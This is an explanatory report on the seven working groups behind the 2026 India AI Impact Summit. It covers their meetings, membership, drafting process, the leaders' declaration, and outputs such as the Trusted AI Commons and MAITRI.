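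The working group had its own public sessions. Elets eGov, whose parent company helped to organise the meeting, described them in detail. All three co-chairing countries had speakers: Ghosh, Verweij and Arwin Datumaya Wahyudi Sumari, an adviser to the chief of staff of the Indonesian Air Force, who joined online.

Two panels then discussed proposals the group was considering. One panel, which included Suhel Bidani of the Gates Foundation and Nitin Saxena of IIT Kanpur, discussed who would govern and maintain a "Global AI Impact Commons", a set of shared AI resources that countries could trust, combine and adapt for their own use. On the other panel, Verweij, Deepak Mishra of the World Bank, Maya Sherman of the Israeli embassy and Nakul Jain of Wadhwani AI Global discussed how judges of the proposed Global AI Impact Awards could measure impact and whether prizes should lead to funding. Government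 delegates and international organisations then met in a closed session, which Bhatia moderated, to settle the main points of the group's deliverables.

Four days later the Inclusion group met at IIT Hyderabad. The longest account is *IndiaAI, MeitY, and IIT Hyderabad Host Inclusion for Social Empowerment Working Group* (Bhat, 2026). It opens identically to NeGD's *IndiaAI, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), and IIT Hyderabad Host*, so it is probably the ministry's press release and not independent reporting. Schneider, the Swiss ambassador, called for cooperation between governments and other stakeholders and mentioned an alliance for advancing inclusion through AI. Nigeria, the other co-chair, does not appear in the account. Telangana, the host state, sent a joint director for e-governance.

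Intel, Honeywell and MathWorks, an American software company, had speakers on the first panel, and Shailesh Kumar of the Indian telecoms company Reliance Jio gave a technical keynote. *Democratising artificial intelligence and imagining the future of work* (Dharapuram, 2026), an article on the institute's own website, gives more detail on what the panellists said. Swarup Medasani of MathWorks said that the concentration of computing power in a few hands was a barrier to inclusion. Panellists thought that smaller models that run on local devices were part of the solution. They wanted standards and accountability but thought that strict regulation at this stage could slow AI down. The second panel was mostly about health care. Sri Vasireddy of the REAN Foundation said that even the best diagnosis does little good if patients stop following medical advice.

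Dharapuram called the day a "pre-summit event" and described only the panels. According to Bhat, it also included start-up pitches and ended with a closed hybrid meeting of the working group to consolidate its recommendations.

The last meeting, on resilience and efficiency, took place at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru on 20 January. IndiaAI had listed the date as tentative, but Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Bengaluru* and the Kotak IISc AI–ML Centre's *From Scale to Resilience* (2026) both confirm it. *From Scale to Resilience* covers only a public event that it describes as part of the working group meeting.

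Shalini Rajneesh, Karnataka's chief secretary, and Shashank Misra, a joint secretary from the power ministry, were among the opening speakers. The report mentions neither Agarwal, the group's Indian chair, nor any French representative. Venkat Padmanabhan of Microsoft Research India and Prateek Jain of Google DeepMind gave talks in a session on shortages of data and computing power, and Devi Prasad Shetty of the hospital group Narayana Health gave a keynote on AI research and its impact. A final panel asked how to make AI affordable, accessible and responsible, and what was missing in policy, funding and technology. No session title mentions energy or water use, which are central to IndiaAI's description of the group, though speakers may well have discussed them.

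### The delay and the missing online meetings

Only the Chennai and Bhubaneswar meetings were held by the December deadline, and the other five took place within a 16-day period in January. The groups' work was also late. Delegates in Lucknow were still settling the main points of their deliverables 35 days before the summit, and the Inclusion group was still consolidating its recommendations 31 days before. The organisers did not explain the delay. One likely reason is that each meeting depended on a university or state government, and two also had to fit in with regional conferences.

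There is much less evidence for the online meetings. The November invitations to the resources and Inclusion groups cover only the first round, and no agenda, invitation or report for a second or third round has been found for any group.

The economic growth group probably held all three of its planned online meetings. The best indirect evidence is that Press Information Bureau and Elets eGov both called its closed session in Lucknow the group's "Fourth Meeting", which fits the plan of three online meetings followed by a hybrid one. Both accounts come from organisers and may share a source, but there is no obvious reason to invent the number. The other six groups may also have held all three online meetings, but their reports do not number the meetings.

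The schedules on IndiaAI's pages for the Science, Resilience and Economic Growth groups each list only the hybrid meeting. The Economic Growth group had apparently met three times before Lucknow, so the absence of online meetings from the schedules is weak evidence that they did not take place. None of the three pages has minutes or an attendance list, and no minutes are known to have appeared elsewhere. The public record of the closed sessions in Mumbai, Lucknow and Hyderabad consists of a few sentences on their purpose, with nothing on which governments spoke, what they proposed or where they disagreed.

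## What participants and observers say about membership, drafting and results

### Who belonged to the groups

The number of countries in the working groups depends on what counts as taking part. According to the Press Information Bureau, over 100 countries had "engaged" through the groups by 8 February 2026. The Democratizing AI Resources group alone brought together over 30 countries and several international organisations, according to the notes to Singh and Garg's interview.

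Both figures can be correct, because one covers all seven groups and the other covers a single group. If each group had 30 member countries, the seven groups would have had 210 places, which 105 countries could have filled by joining two groups each. But the Bureau did not define "engaged" or name the countries, so the count might include governments that only registered for one online call as well as those that helped write a text.

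Safirulla had given a higher figure in December, when he told the Chennai conclave that each group brought together experts from "112 countries and international organisations", IIT Madras reported. Taken literally, this contradicts the figure for Garg's group, but Safirulla probably meant the total for all seven groups. It is unclear whether the 112 includes the organisations.

Other counts in the press cover countries that attended the summit or endorsed its declaration. A country could do either without joining a working group. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* puts attendance at about 118 countries. The list of endorsers that the Ministry of External Affairs published with the leaders' declaration has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

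IndiaAI's page for the economic growth group lists only its leaders, and no member list has been found for any other group. The only participants that can be named with confidence are therefore India and its eleven known co-chairs: Brazil, Canada, Egypt, France, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore and Switzerland.

S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, told a Washington think tank on 8 December 2025 that about 14 countries were co-chairing the groups with India (CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025)), so about three co-chairing countries probably remain unidentified. Some of them may well have co-chaired the Human Capital group, which has no known co-chair.

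Endorsements of the groups' texts point to some other likely participants. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from a think tank in Kochi, names seven of the 22 countries that endorsed the safety group's main text. Six of the seven co-chaired a working group, and the other is the United Kingdom. The UN children's agency, UNICEF, also endorsed the text, and the International Labour Organization (ILO) helped to produce a playbook on jobs. These endorsements and the ILO's work on the playbook don't prove that the United Kingdom, UNICEF or the ILO sat in a working group.

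Companies did not take part, at least in the safety group. Ravindran interrupted his interviewer to say that only governments and international organisations did (Singh and Ravindran). The company speakers in Chennai appeared on the public panels.

### How the groups wrote their texts

Work on the texts began before any group met in person. On 8 December, three days before the Chennai meeting, Krishnan told CSIS that high-level expert groups were working on documents for all seven themes, and that India also wanted agreement on a leaders' declaration. The Carnegie Endowment's Indian centre hoped that a dialogue it had held would feed into the groups' "zero drafts", the first versions of their texts.

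Ravindran has given the most detailed account of how one of these texts developed. He said that "we" framed a base document, which borrowed principles from India's AI governance guidelines, and that several rounds of discussion turned it into the safety group's guidance note. He did not say whether "we" included Brazil and Japan. Like the Indian guidelines, the note covered ways of enabling AI, such as training and access to computing power, as well as ways of regulating it.

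According to Ravindran, the three co-chairs discussed mechanisms and wording but never disagreed about what the texts should focus on. He attributed this to a shared belief that regulation should not stifle the adoption of AI. No matching account from the Brazilian or Japanese co-chair is known, so Ravindran's account is the only evidence that they agreed.

According to the notes to his interview, Garg's group shaped its agenda through consultations, bilateral talks and outreach beyond official channels, rather than starting from the positions of the leading AI countries. The concerns that emerged were the concentration of computing power, poor access to good data, dependence on foreign platforms, and the risk that much of the Global South would be left out. Much of this was already in the Issue Note that governments received before the first meeting, so the consultations may have confirmed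 the organisers' views more than they formed them.

Data Privacy Brasil, a Brazilian research organisation outside the working groups, prepared the slides *Civil society open meeting* (2026) for a meeting on 6 February. The slides list two products of the safety group "so far": an open repository called the AI Safety Commons, and a guidance note that mentioned red lines (uses of AI that governments should rule out altogether) and the involvement of groups outside government. According to the slides, Brazil was trying to widen the discussion of safety to include development and sovereignty.

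It is not clear what happened to the red lines. Ravindran did not mention them when he described the finished note. He said the note identifies the issues a national policy should address and leaves the answers to each country. He thought almost none of the countries that supported it would have done so if it had been prescriptive.

### From the drafts to the declaration

The leaders' declaration was nearly finished more than a week before the leaders met. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which its secretariat sent to national delegations on 10 February, contains a revised draft. The draft's paragraphs on the seven themes match the final text apart from a comma. Elsewhere, the main differences are that the final text corrects the English and the draft leaves blanks for the number and names of the endorsing countries. In a note dated 13 February, the Council circulated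 the declaration for the European Commission to endorse on the EU's behalf.

The working groups last met in India on 20 January. That left three weeks to settle how the declaration would describe the seven groups' work and to show European governments a revised draft.

The summit presented that work publicly on 18 February, its third day. The inaugural session opened with conversations about the groups' main deliverables, according to Digital India's *India’s vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* (2026). This short official notice does not name the groups' speakers or list the deliverables. The wording had hardly changed since 10 February, so the session was an announcement rather than a negotiation.

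The table lists each group's main output, the verb governments used for it in the declaration, and the number of separate endorsements CPPR reported.

| Working group | Main output | Verb in the declaration | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Voluntary principles for training and retraining workers | "take note" | 24 countries |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, a platform for sharing knowledge and practices | "take note" | 20 countries and UNICEF |
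| Safe and Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a repository of safety tools | "recognize" | 22 countries and UNICEF |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Voluntary principles for resilient and energy-efficient AI | "recognize" | Not reported |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions, for pooling research capabilities | "take note" | Not reported |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note" | 22 countries |
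| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses of AI | "take note" | Not reported |

In diplomatic language, to "take note" of a document is to acknowledge that it exists without approving it. "Recognize" implies slightly more approval, but the declaration also describes the outputs as voluntary. Governments that wanted to back a particular text had to endorse it separately. Only 24 countries endorsed the most popular text in the table, compared with 90 for the declaration.

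The declaration mentions the inclusion group's platform without naming it. The alliance fits the description, and a May 2026 policy brief from the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries run jointly, describes the alliance in similar terms. The brief also lists two playbooks. One, on AI infrastructure, came under the resilience theme. The ILO worked on the other, the Equitable AI Transitions Playbook, which is about helping workers through the transition to AI. It is probably the playbook on "AI workforce development" that the declaration mentions.

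The proposed Global AI Impact Awards seem to have been dropped. The economic growth group devoted a panel in Lucknow to how the awards should be judged, but they appear in neither the declaration nor *Key Outcomes*, IndiaAI's official collection of summit documents. Absence from *Key Outcomes* is only weak evidence that a project ended, however, because the collection also lacks the Global AI Impact Commons and both playbooks.

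### The charter and the MAITRI platform

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a voluntary framework for widening access to basic AI resources, supporting innovation that suits local needs, and making countries' AI ecosystems more resilient. The declaration stresses that the charter is non-binding and respects national laws.

In December, Odisha's top IT official expected more than 50 countries to finalise a "global charter" in New Delhi, but CPPR reports 22 signatories. The working group had over 30 countries, so at least nine of its members had not signed when CPPR made its count. The notes to Garg's interview describe the charter as "adopted" in the final declaration, which overstates what the 90 governments did.

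MAITRI was the same group's plan for putting the charter's aims into practice. Garg introduced it at a summit session on 20 February, for which Digital Watch's *Collaborative AI Network* (2026) has a transcript. The name means "friendship" in Hindi. Garg spelled it out as multi-stakeholder AI for resilient and trustworthy infrastructure, after briefly forgetting what the T stood for. (The order of the letters suggests that "trustworthy" comes first in the official version.)

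The idea was to help countries get the basic resources of AI. Garg described participation as voluntary, modular and "non-commitment", so a country could presumably join the work on datasets without joining the work on computing power. He expected each resource to need its own mechanism. He spent most of his time on data, which he thought had to be easy to find, trustworthy, compatible with other data and usable across different systems. In the longer term, he hoped AI resources would become a form of digital public infrastructure.

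In February Garg said only that a platform "has been suggested". Three months later, the notes to his interview listed MAITRI as one of the group's two key outcomes, but described the real work as just beginning. The declaration does not mention it, and IndiaAI's collection has no document on it. On this evidence MAITRI was still a proposal in May 2026, with no known budget, host or list of participating countries.

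### The Trusted AI Commons

The Trusted AI Commons is the best documented of the groups' outputs. CPPR describes it as an open, federated repository, meaning it links resources held by different organisations. These resources include benchmarks, auditing tools, methods for reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it). Any country can use them and adapt them to its own rules, though they are intended mainly for countries with little capacity of their own.

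India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group is to meet twice a year, and volunteers contribute the content. The endorsers include Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. They accepted no liability and no duty to audit.

The Trusted AI Commons is almost certainly the AI Safety Commons of the Chennai meeting under a new name. Digital India's announcement of that meeting described a very similar collection of resources. On 6 February, Data Privacy Brasil's slides still paired the "AI Safety Commons" with a guidance note, but the draft declaration four days later used the name "Trusted AI Commons" alongside a guidance note. Abhishek Singh, the head of IndiaAI, had meanwhile used a third name, "Trust Commons", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety*.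 No official is known to have announced or explained the change.

It does fit the language of the declaration, which does not contain the word "safety" and gives the group's theme as "Secure and Trusted AI". Ravindran was annoyed by Western press reports that India had sidelined safety, and replied that more than 60 percent of the summit's events and discussions had dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". That category is too broad to show whether safety was sidelined. In December, Krishnan had said openly that the organisers had tried to shift the emphasis from safety to human development.

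Data Privacy Brasil had the opposite complaint. It objected in its slides that existential risk and autonomous weapons, which it considered priorities of the Global North, dominated the discussion and drew attention away from discrimination, disinformation and decent work. The two sets of critics meant different things by safety. The Commons, which has tools for testing bias and auditing systems, comes closer to what the Brazilian group wanted.

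The main weakness of the Commons is its funding. Before the summit, Singh said India would propose a common funding facility for its shared repositories, but the declaration does not include one. In June 2026 Ravindran said the Commons had not received enough funding to develop its own tools and would, for now, collect and publicise other people's. He hoped research money would follow once users could see the gaps. He said Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had all supported the idea, but he did not mention any contributions from them.

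Other institutions have offered practical help. Ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that works with the OECD, met in New Delhi on 20 February. They backed a call for more open-source tools for the OECD's catalogue, which would also contribute to the Commons (GPAI, 2026). *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory’s activities at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* records that the OECD launched the call at the summit. Ravindran said the OECD had also agreed to point users of its repositories to material in the Commons.

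Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) argue in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* that open access is not enough to make a repository a commons. In a real commons, they say, the communities that create the resources share in the value and have a say in how the resources are run. Without such rules, large AI companies can take openly licensed data and software and give nothing back. Their criticism is aimed at the Global AI Impact Commons, which has no known governing body. The Trusted AI Commons does have a secretariat and steering group, but it is unclear whether these give a voice to the people who produce the tools or are affected by them.

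### Access for civil society

Data Privacy Brasil's slides contain the most direct criticism of how the preparations treated organisations outside government. The group wrote that there were "no formal participation mechanisms", that access was worse than at the Internet Governance Forum, and that taking part depended on informal diplomacy and personal networks. It also complained that nobody had explained how civil society's views would be considered in the negotiations on the declaration. By then it was too late to have much influence, as the nearly final draft went to European governments four days later.

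The organisers are not known to have answered these points directly, but several of their statements partly address them. Krishnan called AI a "multi-stakeholder effort" in which civil society had to play its part. Garg's group claimed to have reached beyond official channels, and Ravindran said the guidance note drew on a lot of input from people in the Global South. IndiaAI's page for the economic growth group has a suggestion form open to anyone. None of these gave an outside organisation a seat in a group, a right to see drafts or a promise of a response.

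IT for Change, an Indian non-profit that works on digital rights and development, took part in three consultations organised by the chairs of the Human Capital, Resilience and Democratizing AI Resources groups. This shows that at least three chairs sought outside views, which supports Garg's account of his own group. It does not contradict the Brazilian criticism, which was about formal rights. A chair who invites an organisation to one consultation can leave it out of the next, and an Indian organisation was better placed to be invited than one in São Paulo or Nairobi. IT for Change does not say what its advice changed.

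The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, held seven events before the summit with the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi. The government accredited four of them. The Initiative also helped 52 civil society leaders attend the summit. The partners attributed some of this access to the Centre's existing relationship with the Indian government, but the access did not include a place in a working group.

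Some complaints concern the summit week rather than how the working groups had operated over the previous months or who could take part in drafting. CUTS's *THE TALK* (2026), a daily bulletin from an Indian consumer and policy organisation, reported chaos at the entrances on 17 February, when nearly 200,000 people overwhelmed the system. CPPR, drawing on a report in Tech Policy Press, criticised the programme because company heads and political leaders had their own high-level forums while civil society and trade unions had no equivalent.

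### The outputs in mid-2026

Four months after the summit, the groups' outputs were at different stages, with the Global AI Impact Commons probably the furthest along. Ravindran said in June that it already held several case studies and that its team was working with philanthropic funders. He described it as a place where, for example, an education official could search for AI systems that had helped schools elsewhere. This is more modest than the shared, reusable AI resources that the panel in Lucknow had discussed, though the collection could still grow into that.

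The Trusted AI Commons had begun to gather material, but its formal announcement was still to come. Ravindran called the network of science institutions a proposal and said people would have to see how the initiatives in general took shape. He also described a less official result, the Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI. Research institutes and civil society organisations set it up themselves and launched it at the summit with the IndiaAI Mission's approval. It has no government backing, but it gives some outside organisations a continuing role in the safety group's subject.

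It is unconfirmed whether the Trusted AI Commons opened in the second half of 2026 or whether MAITRI progressed beyond a proposal. Switzerland, which co-chaired the inclusion group, is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Ravindran hoped the Swiss would keep the focus on the Global South and persuade countries to commit more resources to carrying out what they had agreed.
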